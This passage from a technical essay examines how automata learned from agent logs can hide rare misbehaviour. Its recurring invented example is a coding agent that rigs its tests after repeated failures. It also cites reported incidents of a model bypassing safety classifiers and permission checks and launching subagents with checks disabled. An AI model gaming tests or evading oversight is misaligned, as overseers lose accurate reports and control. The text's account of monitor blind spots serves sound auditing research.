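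K-tails keeps the states apart, but this result is fragile because k-tails checks only which labels occur, not how often. A single test edit in 20, or a single labelling error, would have been enough to separate them. If the agent had also edited the tests after one of the 1,000 first failures, both states would have the same two arrows, and k-tails with $k=1$ would merge them. AIC and the likelihood-ratio test at 0.01 would still keep them apart.

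More logs would help with some of these rules, but no amount would help with one state per label. At the same rates, the likelihood-ratio test would separate the states even at 10⁻¹⁵ with about twice as many logs, and Alergia at 0.05 would separate them with a little over three times as many.

(The Bayesian learner's decision on the same counts depended on its priors.)

### When the merge comes through the second failure

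The table makes survival look easier than it is, because merging the first two failures can also merge the third. If the agent always edits the code after a second failure, the next step doesn't distinguish that failure from a first one. But merging those two states forces the third failure into the same state, because the same labels lead from the first failure to the second and from the second to the third. A learner that tests only the pair it set out to merge would accept the merge and lose the context, even with k-tails. The entries under "context kept" therefore assume that the learner also tests forced merges and rejects the whole merge if any of them fails.

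AIC scores a merge and all the merges it forces as a single total, so savings elsewhere in the tree can offset the loss of context. When two states really are the same, merging them saves one unit for each arrow removed and loses about half a unit of log-likelihood on average, for a net gain of about half a unit. A little over thirty such arrows would offset the loss of 16.1 units. The runs that continue after a second or third failure could easily supply that many, especially if they are long and varied. The likelihood-ratio test has a similar weakness because it also judges the merge as a whole.

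FlexFringe reduces this problem by leaving rarely visited states out of both sides of the calculation. But if the third failure is among the rarely visited states, its test edits no longer count against the merge.

### What a merge does to the finding

The merged state's 0.4% is the average of the two original probabilities, weighted by visits:

$$p=\frac{n_1p_1+n_3p_3}{n_1+n_3}$$

The more often the harmless situation occurs, the closer $p$ gets to the harmless rate. Suppose the agent improves, so that it fails three times in a row half as often. Then $p$ falls by about half, even though the agent is still just as likely to rig the tests after three failures in a row.

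The merged model predicts the correct total of four test edits but places nearly all of them after the wrong failure. It predicts 3.92 after first failures, where none occurred, and only 0.08 after third failures, where all four occurred. This could easily mislead a developer who uses the model to choose a safeguard. Stopping the agent after its second failure would have prevented all four test edits in the logs. The merged model predicts that this would prevent only about 2% of them, so the developer would probably decide that the safeguard wasn't worth the interruptions.

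Another merge can dilute a second rare failure in the same way. Suppose the agent also edits the tests in 4 of the 20 cases where they time out. At α = 0.05, the difference between this 20% and the merged state's 0.4% is within Alergia's allowance, so Alergia merges again if the rest of the runs also match. The test-edit probability is then 8/1,040, or 0.8%, and the model no longer shows that two specific triggers each led to a test edit one time in five.

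Merging leaves an *edit-tests* transition in the diagram, so an auditor can still find it, go back to the logs behind it, and see that all the runs had failed repeatedly. But the auditor may not think 0.4% is worth checking.

### Sinks and pooled labels

Verwer and Hammerschmidt call merges of infrequent states "somewhat arbitrary" and added several settings to FlexFringe to deal with them. In their tests on artificial data, they used these values:

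| Setting | Value | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|
| Visits needed to be a merge candidate | 25 | The state becomes a sink, and the learner never chooses it for a merge |
| Visits needed for a test | 15 | If another merge forces this state to merge, the learner does not test it |
| Occurrences needed for a label | 10 | The test pools the label with other rare ones |

The coding agent's third failure has 20 visits, which makes it a sink. The learner won't choose to merge a sink into a busier state, so the failure keeps its place in the tree and its own counts until the end, unless another merge forces it to merge. But by default FlexFringe omits it from the printed model, along with the transitions that lead to it and everything after it. The diagram shows an agent that fails twice and edits the code again, with no arrow for a third failure. A replay of the nine-step log stops after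 six steps.

An option adds the sinks to the printout, so this loss is avoidable. But the auditor has to know the option exists, and a diagram with missing states looks just like a complete one.

If the learner merges the second failure into the first, it must also merge the sink. Twenty visits are enough for the learner to run its test at that point. With 12 visits, it would run no test and would merge the state into the common one even if the agent had edited the tests all 12 times.

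Statistical tests are unreliable when a label has only a few occurrences, so a common but less visible step is to pool rare labels by adding their counts and testing the total. Verwer and Hammerschmidt noticed that simple pooling can hide obvious differences. If one state often leads to *search* and rarely to *read*, and another does the reverse, the totals can be equal. Verwer and Hammerschmidt therefore build two pools, one of labels rare in the first state and one of labels rare in the second.

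This solves the problem for labels that are common in one of the states, but not for labels that are rare in both, because FlexFringe adds those to both pools. For example, two states might have 20 visits each. In one, the agent edited the code 16 times and asked a person for help 4 times. In the other, it edited the code 16 times and cheated by editing the tests 4 times. With a threshold of 5, both pools contain 4 occurrences for each state, so FlexFringe finds no difference between asking for help and cheating.

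Verwer and Hammerschmidt suggest a threshold of 1 for software logs, since the presence or absence of a label often matters there. That seems the right choice for agents too, because an agent's safest and most dangerous actions may both be rare.

### Deleting rare behaviour on purpose

The losses described so far are side effects of learning. Some methods delete rare behaviour deliberately, usually because their users want to know what normally happens.

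Cho and colleagues delete a transition if it occurs exactly once in all the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. They do this to remove "one-off digressions" from a model of the agent's usual workflow. The coding agent's four test edits would survive, because the filter counts them as one transition that occurs four times. A quarter of the logs would probably contain about one such edit, and the filter would then delete the arrow from *fail* to *edit-tests*.

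The filter never deletes states, so *edit-tests* would still appear in the diagram. The filter would also keep the arrow from *edit-tests* to *pass*, because it is that state's only continuation. But no arrow would lead into *edit-tests*, so the diagram wouldn't show how the agent got there.

Replay fitness is supposed to measure how much this filter loses, but a single incident barely changes it. In the nine-step log, replay would stop at the test edit, after seven steps, giving a fitness of 0.78. Averaging that with 999 runs that replay perfectly gives 0.9998, which rounds to 1.000. Cho and colleagues noticed a small effect of this kind in several of their experiments, where fitness was slightly lower on the training traces than on new ones. They attributed the difference to rare transitions in the training data.

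Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave the learned chain intact and delete from a summary of it. Most of their agent's steps are exploration, which makes the full chain hard to read, and they want a short explanation of how the agent succeeds. One of their methods keeps only the shortest paths to success. The other has three steps:

1. Keep only the $k$ most probable transitions from each state.
2. Delete every state from which the agent can no longer reach success.
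3. Combine each group of states that can all reach one another into a single state.

With $k=1$, the first step would delete the coding agent's test edits even if the learner had kept the third failure separate, because the agent still edits the code 80% of the time. With $k=2$, the test edits would survive. They would also survive the second step, because a rigged test run counts as a success. If an agent deleted a customer's data and then got stuck, the second step would remove that behavior from the model.

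The third step can also hide important actions. On one machine, reading a particular file was important to the agent's success, but in the summary that action falls inside a group of 11 states that mostly represent exploration. An auditor who receives such a summary should ask for the full chain, which still exists.

Deleting rare behavior before learning removes it most thoroughly. This approach comes from specification mining, a branch of software engineering that infers rules for using a program library from recordings of programs that use it. Lo and Khoo (2006), in *SMArTIC*, describe an early system by Glenn Ammons and colleagues that learned a probabilistic automaton, pruned the unlikely transitions and then dropped the probabilities. The reasoning was that most programs use a library correctly, so rare transitions are probably bugs. Lo and Khoo argue that this prunes too late, because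 the errors have already influenced the learner and removing transitions can break the automaton into pieces.

Their own system filters out suspicious traces first. It looks for rules of the form "after A, B eventually happens" and calculates each rule's confidence, the share of cases in which it holds. When a rule holds in nearly all cases, the system treats every trace that breaks it as an outlier and removes it.

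One such rule in the coding agent's logs is that the agent eventually edits the code after a failed test run. Each third failure follows a second one, so the logs contain at least 1,040 test failures. If every run that went back to the code counts as following the rule, the rule held after all but four of these failures, a confidence of at least 99.6%. The exceptions come from the four runs in which the agent rigged the tests and stopped. The filter would remove exactly those runs, so the rigging would not survive in any of the four senses. If the agent had never rigged a test, the rule would have had a confidence of 100%, and the filter would not have used it.

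Lo and Khoo wanted to recover the correct way to use a library, so resistance to errors suited their purpose. They tested their approach by injecting erroneous calls into simulated traces, and they considered a miner good if these errors hardly affected its results. This resistance is a defect in an audit, because a learner designed to ignore errors in its input will also ignore an agent's rare misbehaviour. An auditor who uses a tool from this tradition should therefore check how it processes the logs before learning begins, because the finished model will not show this.

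### Over-generalisation

Merging also makes the model accept sequences that were never logged, and some of this is necessary. In the two sets of coding-agent traces that Cho and colleagues studied, 82% of the runs followed a unique sequence of steps, so a model that accepted only logged sequences would reject most new runs. But a model over-generalises when it accepts sequences that the system would never produce.

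Kabir, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristic-based Mining of Service Behavioral Models from Interaction Traces*, give a simple example. An online shop sends regular customers their goods after they have paid, and premium customers before. The logs contain one order of each kind:

- regular login, order, invoice, pay, ship
- premium login, order, ship, invoice, pay

K-tails with $k=1$ merges states that have the same next step, whichever customer they belong to. The model then allows a regular customer to log in, order and receive the goods without paying. With $k=2$, the learner merges the two states followed by an invoice and a payment. In that model, a regular customer can pay and never receive anything, and a premium customer can receive two shipments for one order.

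The login determines the correct order of the later steps, but k-tails only compares what comes next, so it loses the distinction. The coding agent has the same structure, with the number of failures in place of the login. In an audit, over-generalisation therefore suggests dangers that don't exist, such as test edits after a first failure, and makes the real danger harder to locate.

Lo and Khoo try to limit over-generalisation by grouping similar traces and learning a separate automaton for each group. But their similarity measure deliberately ignores how often a loop repeats. This makes sense for a program that processes three files one day and ten the next. For the coding agent, the measure would treat one failure and three failures as the same pattern, although the number of failures is what matters.

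### A test on server logs

A direct test of whether rare failures survive would be to plant a known one in an agent's logs, learn a model from those logs and check whether the failure appears in the model. Verwer and Hammerschmidt ran a related experiment that shows how heavy merging affects a model's ability to detect abnormal behaviour. They used logs from HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many servers.

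They trained FlexFringe on 4,855 normal traces and tested it on 553,366 other normal traces and 16,838 abnormal ones. They compared two models, one learned with AIC and one with the likelihood-ratio test at $\alpha=10^{-15}$, which merges much more. Each model raised an alarm if a trace contained a step for which the model had no transition, or if the trace ended in a state where no training trace had ended. The baseline was DeepLog, an earlier neural-network system.

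| Model | Missed anomalies, of 16,838 | False alarms, of 553,366 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, lightly merged | 1 | 4,132 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood ratio, heavily merged | 624 | 330 | 0.97 |
| DeepLog | 619 | 833 | 0.96 |

The F1 score is a standard measure of detection:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of anomalies caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of anomalies missed. A miss and a false alarm lower the score by about the same amount. Going from the lightly merged model to the heavily merged one removes 3,802 false alarms and adds 623 misses, or about six false alarms avoided per extra miss. F1 counts that as a clear improvement. An auditor who would rather read six harmless traces than miss one dangerous one should choose the model with the lower score.

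Verwer and Hammerschmidt also found the heavily merged model much harder to interpret, with many loops that were probably wrong. For example, it seemed to allow one event to repeat forever, which the real system presumably cannot do. These loops probably explain many of the 624 misses, since a model that allows almost any repetition will accept many abnormal traces.

This is evidence about over-generalisation. It doesn't show whether merging loses logged failures, because the training data contained no anomalies. If it had, both models would have accepted those traces, since merging never removes a logged trace, and neither would have raised an alarm if the same anomalies happened again. An auditor who uses a model this way needs training logs without anomalies, which are hard to get when rigged test runs look like successes.

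Missing only one abnormal trace is also less impressive than it sounds, because many of the abnormal traces contained events that never occurred in the training data. Checking each trace against a list of known events would have caught those without an automaton.

Some of the 4,132 false alarms may have been justified. Verwer and Hammerschmidt looked through them and describe four common types:

- Some traces began in a very unusual way. One such beginning occurred in only 63 test traces, while 139,761 shared its first two events. The data set labels these traces normal, but Verwer and Hammerschmidt would want an alarm.
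- Some contained events that were absent from the training data. They consider these clearly abnormal too.
- Some repeated events in ways that the model did not allow. These were real mistakes by the learner.
- Some passed through states that the training traces had rarely visited, and then took a step that was missing there.

The last type is the most relevant to rare failures. In Verwer and Hammerschmidt's example, the training traces had reached a state 20 times, as often as the coding agent reached a third failure, and one of two events had always come next. A normal test trace then continued from that state with a different event, and the model raised a false alarm. A higher sink threshold would have removed the state and prevented the alarm. Verwer and Hammerschmidt call this "bad practice", because "learning such an infrequent state is no mistake". Several parts of the system work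 in parallel, so events can occur in many orders, some of which are bound to be rare. They would rather keep the state and add the missing transition, which they could infer from a similar state with 634 visits.

However, they doubted another rare path in the same model, which only two training traces had followed and which skipped several of the busiest states. They thought the learner had probably made a wrong inference, and they noticed it only because they could inspect the diagram. A rare path in a learned model can be a real event or a bad merge, and an auditor can't tell which from the number on the arrow. When only two traces follow the path, the auditor can read both to check.

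## How many logs does it take to see a rare failure?

No merging rule can preserve a failure that the logs don't contain, so before choosing a learner, an auditor needs to know how many runs it takes for a rare failure to appear.

Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $N$ runs are sound is

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$$

If an auditor sees no failures in $N$ logs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate $p$ is about $3/N$, a result known as the rule of three. The chance of seeing no failures is about $e^{-pN}$, which falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3, because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$.

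For a model built from 20 successful runs, the exact 95% upper limit on the agent's failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%. An agent that fails one run in ten would still succeed 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. The limit holds only if the agent made 20 runs and all succeeded. If somebody picked 20 successes out of a larger set, those successes put no limit on the failure rate.

Deleting transitions that occur only once makes rare failures even harder to see, because a failure must then occur at least twice in the logs to stay in the diagram. If a failure occurs in one run per 1,000 on average, 1,000 logs have a 37% chance of containing no failure and a 37% chance of containing exactly one, so the diagram omits the failure 74% of the time. The odds are the same for the invented coding agent, which makes 4 test edits per 1,000 first failures, if its logs contain only 250 first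 failures.

### Rates that developers have published

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports incidents from real use inside the company. Monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

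A completion is one reply from the model, and an agent's run can contain many. If a run has 100 completions and incidents are independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion means about 1% of runs contain an incident. If incidents cluster in a few bad runs, that share is much smaller. An auditor who learns from whole traces needs the rate per run, and the published figure isn't enough to calculate it.

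According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported that it monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' trajectories over five months, and that no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity. Even for 10 million independent trajectories, the rule of three would put the rate of such alerts below about 3 in 10 million. This limit applies only to alerts, so if the monitor catches only one serious incident in ten, the limit on incidents is ten times higher.

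### Seeing every transition

Cho and colleagues prove a bound on the number of traces needed to recover a whole directly-follows automaton. Let $r$ be the number of transitions in the automaton that unlimited logs would produce, and suppose each appears in a trace with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The chance of missing a particular transition in $N$ traces is at most $e^{-Np_{\min}}$, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $r$ times that. To keep this below $\delta$, the auditor needs

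$$N\ge\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

In the paper's example, SWE-agent has 51 transitions, and the formula gives 693 traces for a $p_{\min}$ of 0.01 and 95% confidence. If the rarest transition appears in only one trace in 10,000, the formula gives about 69,300.

| Share of runs with the transition | Runs to see it once | Runs to see it twice | Runs to see all 51 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
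| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 693 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,930 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 69,300 |

All of these figures are for 95% confidence, and the last column assumes that no transition is rarer than the stated rate.

The bound does not account for the deletion step. The proof in the paper's appendix requires only that every transition appear at least once, but the algorithm then deletes most transitions that occurred exactly once. The extracted automaton can therefore lack transitions that are in the logs. Requiring each transition to appear in two traces fixes this and raises the number of traces needed by about a third, to roughly 920 at a rate of 0.01 and 92,500 at 0.0001.

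The value of 0.01 also seems too high for SWE-agent, where new labels kept appearing until about the 1,200th trace. If every transition occurred in at least 1% of traces, the chance that any was still missing after 1,100 traces would be less than 1 in 1,000. Cho and colleagues suggest that their bound is conservative, because the automaton converges well within the training set. But they judge convergence by replay fitness, which rare transitions hardly affect.

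A more basic problem for an auditor is that the formula requires $p_{\min}$, the rate of the rarest transition, as an input. If nobody has seen the failure, the auditor is still trying to find out that rate.

### Seeing the context often enough

One sighting is enough for the model to accept the trace, but keeping its context can take many more. In the coding agent's original logs, 20 visits to the third-failure state were too few for Alergia to keep it apart from the first failures. With 1,000 clean visits on the other side and $\alpha=0.05$, Alergia separates an observed test-edit rate of 20% from zero once

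$$1.358\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)<0.20$$

which requires $n\ge75$ visits. If a third failure arises only once in 1,000 runs, that is about 75,000 runs. (If every run also adds a clean first failure, the requirement falls to about 50,000.)

These 75 visits give Alergia only about an even chance, because a true rate of 20% will often show up as 17% or 18% in the logs. For a 95% chance of separation, it needs about 165 visits. The following table compares this with the other things an auditor might want from the same agent, which now rigs its tests in one run out of 5,000:

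| What the auditor wants | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The failure appears in the logs | 15,000 |
| It appears twice, so its arrow survives the deletion of one-offs | 23,700 |
| Alergia keeps the context, if the observed rate is exactly 20% | 75,000 |
| Alergia keeps the context with 95% probability | 165,000 |
| The estimated rate after a third failure is within 5 percentage points | 246,000 |

The first, second and last rows are also for 95% probability, and both Alergia rows fix the number of clean visits at 1,000. A more sensitive test needs far fewer runs. AIC, for example, would keep the states separate after five visits to the rare context if one of those visits led to a test edit, but a single labelling error would then also keep them separate.

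### When small errors grow

The probability on one arrow is often just an intermediate result, since an auditor wants the probability that a run ever reaches a harmful state. *ProbGuard*, which uses a learned Markov chain to warn of danger during a run, includes a bound for this purpose, based on a 2020 theorem by Hugo Bazille and colleagues. For a state with two possible next steps, the number of visits must be at least

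$$n\ge\left(\tfrac{11}{10}B\right)^2\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}\left[\tfrac14-\left(\left|\tfrac12-\hat p\right|-\tfrac23\varepsilon\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed probability of one of the steps, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the final answer, and $\delta'$ is the permitted chance of being wrong divided by the number of states. Everything after the first factor is the usual number of samples needed to estimate a single probability. The conditioning number $B$ measures how much an error on one arrow can grow before it reaches the final answer.

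For the coding agent's third failure, with 20 states, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 316 visits if $B=1$. This number grows with the square of $B$, so at $B=10$ it is about 32,000.

In simulated household tasks, *ProbGuard* reports that $B$ ranges from 1 to 481 and that 530 to 100,000 traces are needed. The figure of 100,000 seems too low, because at $B=481$ the printed formula gives more than 10 million visits to each state. In simulated driving, $B$ reaches $10^7$ to $10^8$, and the bound becomes useless.

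Driving is so much worse because the car's abstract state hardly ever changes. The chance of staying in the same state is above 99.9% per step, and some transitions to other states have probabilities below $10^{-5}$. Suppose that at each step a car has a 9 in a million chance of reaching safety and a 1 in a million chance of crashing, so it eventually crashes 10% of the time. If the learner overestimates the crash probability by just one in a million per step, the predicted share of crashes rises to 2/11, or about 18%.

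For driving, *ProbGuard* therefore drops the guarantee for the whole chain and guarantees only the estimated probability that a run reaches the unsafe state. This needs only 185 to 1,016 traces. Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower figure for estimating one proportion to within 10 percentage points. That tolerance is very loose for a rare failure, since a model that gave the coding agent's 0.4% failure a probability of zero would be well within it. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 percentage points would raise the 185 traces to about 1.8 million.

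The experiments deliberately used 30 traces per scenario, far below any of these bounds, to test whether the warnings were useful in practice. If none of the 30 contained a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

### What smoothing can add

To avoid treating every unseen step as impossible, *ProbGuard* adds an imaginary observation to each transition that the developer has marked as valid:

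$$\hat P(s_j\mid s_i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}$$

where $n_{ij}$ counts the logged steps from state $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ is their total from $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of valid transitions from $s_i$. Invalid transitions keep a probability of zero, so a car that has crashed cannot go on to reach its destination.

Smoothing distorts estimates for rarely visited states less when it is restricted to valid steps. If only two kinds of edit can follow a third failure, smoothing changes the coding agent's estimated rate from 4/20 (20%) to 5/22 (23%). Smoothing over 25 labels would lower it to 5/45 (11%).

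Smoothing adds no evidence about how likely an unseen step is. It gives the same probability to every valid step missing from the logs, whether that step is asking a person for help or deleting a database. In a chain that rarely changes state, this can determine the whole prediction. Suppose a car can leave its current state only by stopping safely or crashing, and the logs contain neither. Smoothing makes the two equally likely, so the model predicts a 50% chance of an eventual crash, however many uneventful steps the logs contain.

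The published algorithm builds the chain only from states that at least one trace has visited, although the accompanying text allows every combination of predicates. If the learner follows the algorithm and no trace has reached the unsafe state, smoothing cannot add a transition to that state, so the predicted risk is zero.

### Runs that share a cause

The arithmetic so far treats runs as independent, but agents often attempt the same task many times. Suppose one task in 100 triggers a failure in 10% of runs and the other 99 never do, so the average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 runs on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, the chance of seeing no failure is 37%, as before. With 100 runs on each of ten tasks, it is about 90%, because the sample will probably not include a task that triggers the failure.

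*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that the error always goes in this direction. If runs share a hidden condition $\xi$ and succeed with probability $p(\xi)$, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(\xi)^k\right]\ge\left(\mathbb{E}[p(\xi)]\right)^k$$

by Jensen's inequality. A clean set of logs is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the rule of three suggests. The paper proposes the gap between the two sides as a diagnostic. In the example above, 99% of tasks would have 100 clean runs in a row, while independence predicts only 90%. An auditor would need results from many tasks to notice this.

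Cho and colleagues measured how much dependence raises the number of traces their bound requires, and found an average increase of about 11%. That is reassuring for ordinary transitions, but a failure that only a few tasks can trigger probably needs a much larger correction. For such a failure, the number of different tasks matters more than the number of runs.

### New versions

Logs also go out of date as new models are released. Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and version 5.1 of Mythos and Fable came out on 1 September, 12 weeks after version 5. An auditor who began logging version 5 at its release would have had to collect 825 traces a day to reach 69,300 by the time version 5.1 came out.

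Failure rates can rise or fall between model versions. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed less misaligned behaviour overall than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Opus 5. It cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. A rare failure may also appear only in old logs. Anthropic mentions rare cases of active obfuscation by previous versions of Claude Mythos Preview in its risk report on the model.

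The software around the model changes too, and traces from before such a change come from a different system. For example, OpenAI took a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

Pooling logs from old and new versions can make an agent look safer than the evidence supports. With 9,000 clean runs of an old version and 1,000 of the new one, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.03% for the pooled logs, but 0.3% for the new version alone. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends splitting the logs when its tests of fit fail. But those tests compare step counts and transitions that are mostly ordinary, so they could easily miss a change in a very rare failure. An auditor who knows the release dates should split the logs by version even if the tests pass.

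### Forecasting a failure before it appears

An auditor with access to the model can measure how likely a query is to produce a failure, even if it hasn't produced one yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. For example, two queries that have produced only harmless answers so far may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

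They measure this probability either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs or by sampling many answers. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores from the evaluation. In the tail of many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly in a straight line:

$$\ln\Pr(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

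They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten scores, then extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment. Suppose the worst query in 10 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 100 has $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst in 1,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the worst in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often a prompt would make the model choose the misaligned answer, using only evaluation sets in which none had. The typical error was a factor of about 11,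 compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

A factor of 11 is a large error for a rate, but a forecast that far off can still distinguish a failure expected once in 1,000 queries from one expected once in a million. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set and assumed that deployment queries came from the same distribution. They also caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

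To apply this to the coding agent, the auditor would treat the whole history before an edit as the query and sample the next edit repeatedly. This would take a lot of computation, since each query took 100 to 500 answers in the part of the study that used repeated sampling. The histories must also include the dangerous context. If a third failure occurs in one of every 1,000 runs and the auditor samples 900 runs, there is a 41% chance that the sample contains no third failures. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary histories, and the line through them would be unrelated to what the agent does after its third failure.

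## Can these models pick out failing runs?

An auditor with 100,000 logged runs can read only a few of them, so a model that puts the most likely failures first would save a lot of work. Learned automata do this moderately well for ordinary failures, which are common in the available datasets. If only one run in 1,000 failed, most alarms from the same models would be false.

### Scoring a run with an automaton

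Cho and colleagues replay each run through their directly-follows automaton, which has one state per label, and collect two kinds of features. Per-state features describe what happened in each state, such as how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. Surprise features use the transition probabilities. A step with label $a$ from state $q$ has a surprise of

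$$-\log_2\hat p(q,a)$$

bits, which is 1 for a step with probability 1/2 and about 10 for one with probability 1/1,000. The surprise features include a run's average surprise, its largest surprise and the change from the first half to the second. A classifier made of 200 small decision trees then learns from runs with known outcomes how to combine all these features into a failure score.

| Dataset | Agent's work | AUROC on new runs |
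|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | customer service | 0.941 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 0.903 |
| ATBench | safety tests | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | desktop software | 0.890 |
| τ²-bench airline | customer service | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | code repair | 0.799 |
| τ²-bench retail | customer service | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | desktop software | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | code repair | 0.703 |

Replay fitness alone has an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. Failed runs mostly contain the same kinds of steps as successful ones, so the automaton reproduces both and cannot detect harm made up entirely of ordinary-looking steps. In the customer-service data, an automaton built only from failures had exactly the same structure as one built only from successes.

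Surprise can detect a rare step, but only as it happens. In the invented coding agent's logs, a model with a single state for all test failures gives a test edit a probability of 4/1,020, or 8 bits of surprise. Giving the third failure its own state raises the probability to 4/20 and lowers the surprise to 2.3 bits. Merging the states therefore hides when the agent rigs its tests, but makes the rigging more surprising. Any harmless step that is equally rare, such as asking a person for help, has the same surprise.

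It is less clear how much the automaton contributes to these scores. Cho and colleagues prove that if successful and failed runs come from two probabilistic automata with the same states, the best way to tell them apart is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\sum_t\log\frac{\hat p^-(q_t,a_t)}{\hat p^+(q_t,a_t)}$$

where $\hat p^-$ comes from failed runs and $\hat p^+$ from successful ones. On SWE-agent, a likelihood-ratio score reached an AUROC of only 0.626, so the theorem's assumptions probably don't hold there. The per-state features reached 0.813 with a simple classifier. Features computed directly from the sequence of labels, such as its length and how much it repeats, reached 0.793 without any automaton or message content. The automaton, together with the message lengths and error rates, therefore added only 0.02.

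Information about how a run ended also improves the scores for complete runs. On SWE-agent, the most useful feature was whether the agent reached the point of submitting an answer. Cho and colleagues found that 44% of the failures were long runs stuck in editing loops, and 56% were short runs that nearly always submitted a wrong answer. The coding agent's rigged runs end with passing tests, so a classifier that takes its outcome labels from those tests learns to associate rigging with success.

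### The early-stopping monitor

Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that needs no classifier. It raises an alarm when a run repeats itself too much, as measured by the run's cycle rate and the number of different states it has visited. On SWE-agent runs, the alarm came 32% of the way through on average. The monitor caught 95.5% of failures (recall), and 85.9% of its alarms were correct (precision), which gives an F1 score of 0.904.

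Of these runs, 84.3% failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 84.3% and an F1 score of 0.914, slightly higher than the real monitor's.

By the same figures, about 337 of the roughly 400 test runs failed and 63 succeeded. The monitor caught about 322 of the failures, but a precision of 85.9% means it also raised about 53 false alarms. Stopping the agent at every alarm would therefore have ended about five out of six successful runs. The reported 68% saving in computation includes the work those successful runs still needed to do.

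A stricter threshold on the cycle rate caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms. But the test included only about 63 successful runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%. If one run in 1,000 failed, a monitor with that false-alarm rate and the same recall would flag a real failure in only about 1 of every 400 alarms.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge the problem with F1. They reply that AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, and that their features reach an AUROC of 0.66 when 25% of the run is complete. Of the points they measured, this is the closest to when the monitor raises its alarm on average. Flagging every run would score 0.5. However, the 0.66 comes from a trained classifier that uses the per-state features, not from the monitor's simple rules.

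Measuring at 25% of a run is also a problem because nobody knows a run's final length while it is still going. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt the predictor and got an AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the original 0.799. At 25% completion, it scored 0.630. When they instead gave it the same number of opening turns from every run, chosen to show it a similar amount, it scored 0.566. The final length alone scored 0.614, so much of the apparent early warning probably came from information a live monitor wouldn't have.

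### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each. It solves one nine times and the other only once. A predictor that ignores what happens in a run and scores it by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. But it cannot tell failed from successful attempts at the same task, because they all get the same score.

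AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, so it splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pool}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ covers pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, $A_{\text{cross}}$ covers all other pairs, and $w$ is the first group's share of all pairs. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied in most detail, $w$ was at most 0.07%, so the usual AUROC barely measures whether a predictor can recognise a failing attempt at a given task.

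On about 80,000 SWE-agent runs, a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task in other runs had an AUROC of 0.945. This is slightly higher than Cho and colleagues' best result on any dataset. Their rebuilt predictor had an AUROC of 0.565 after one turn, but only 0.507 when runs were compared within the same task.

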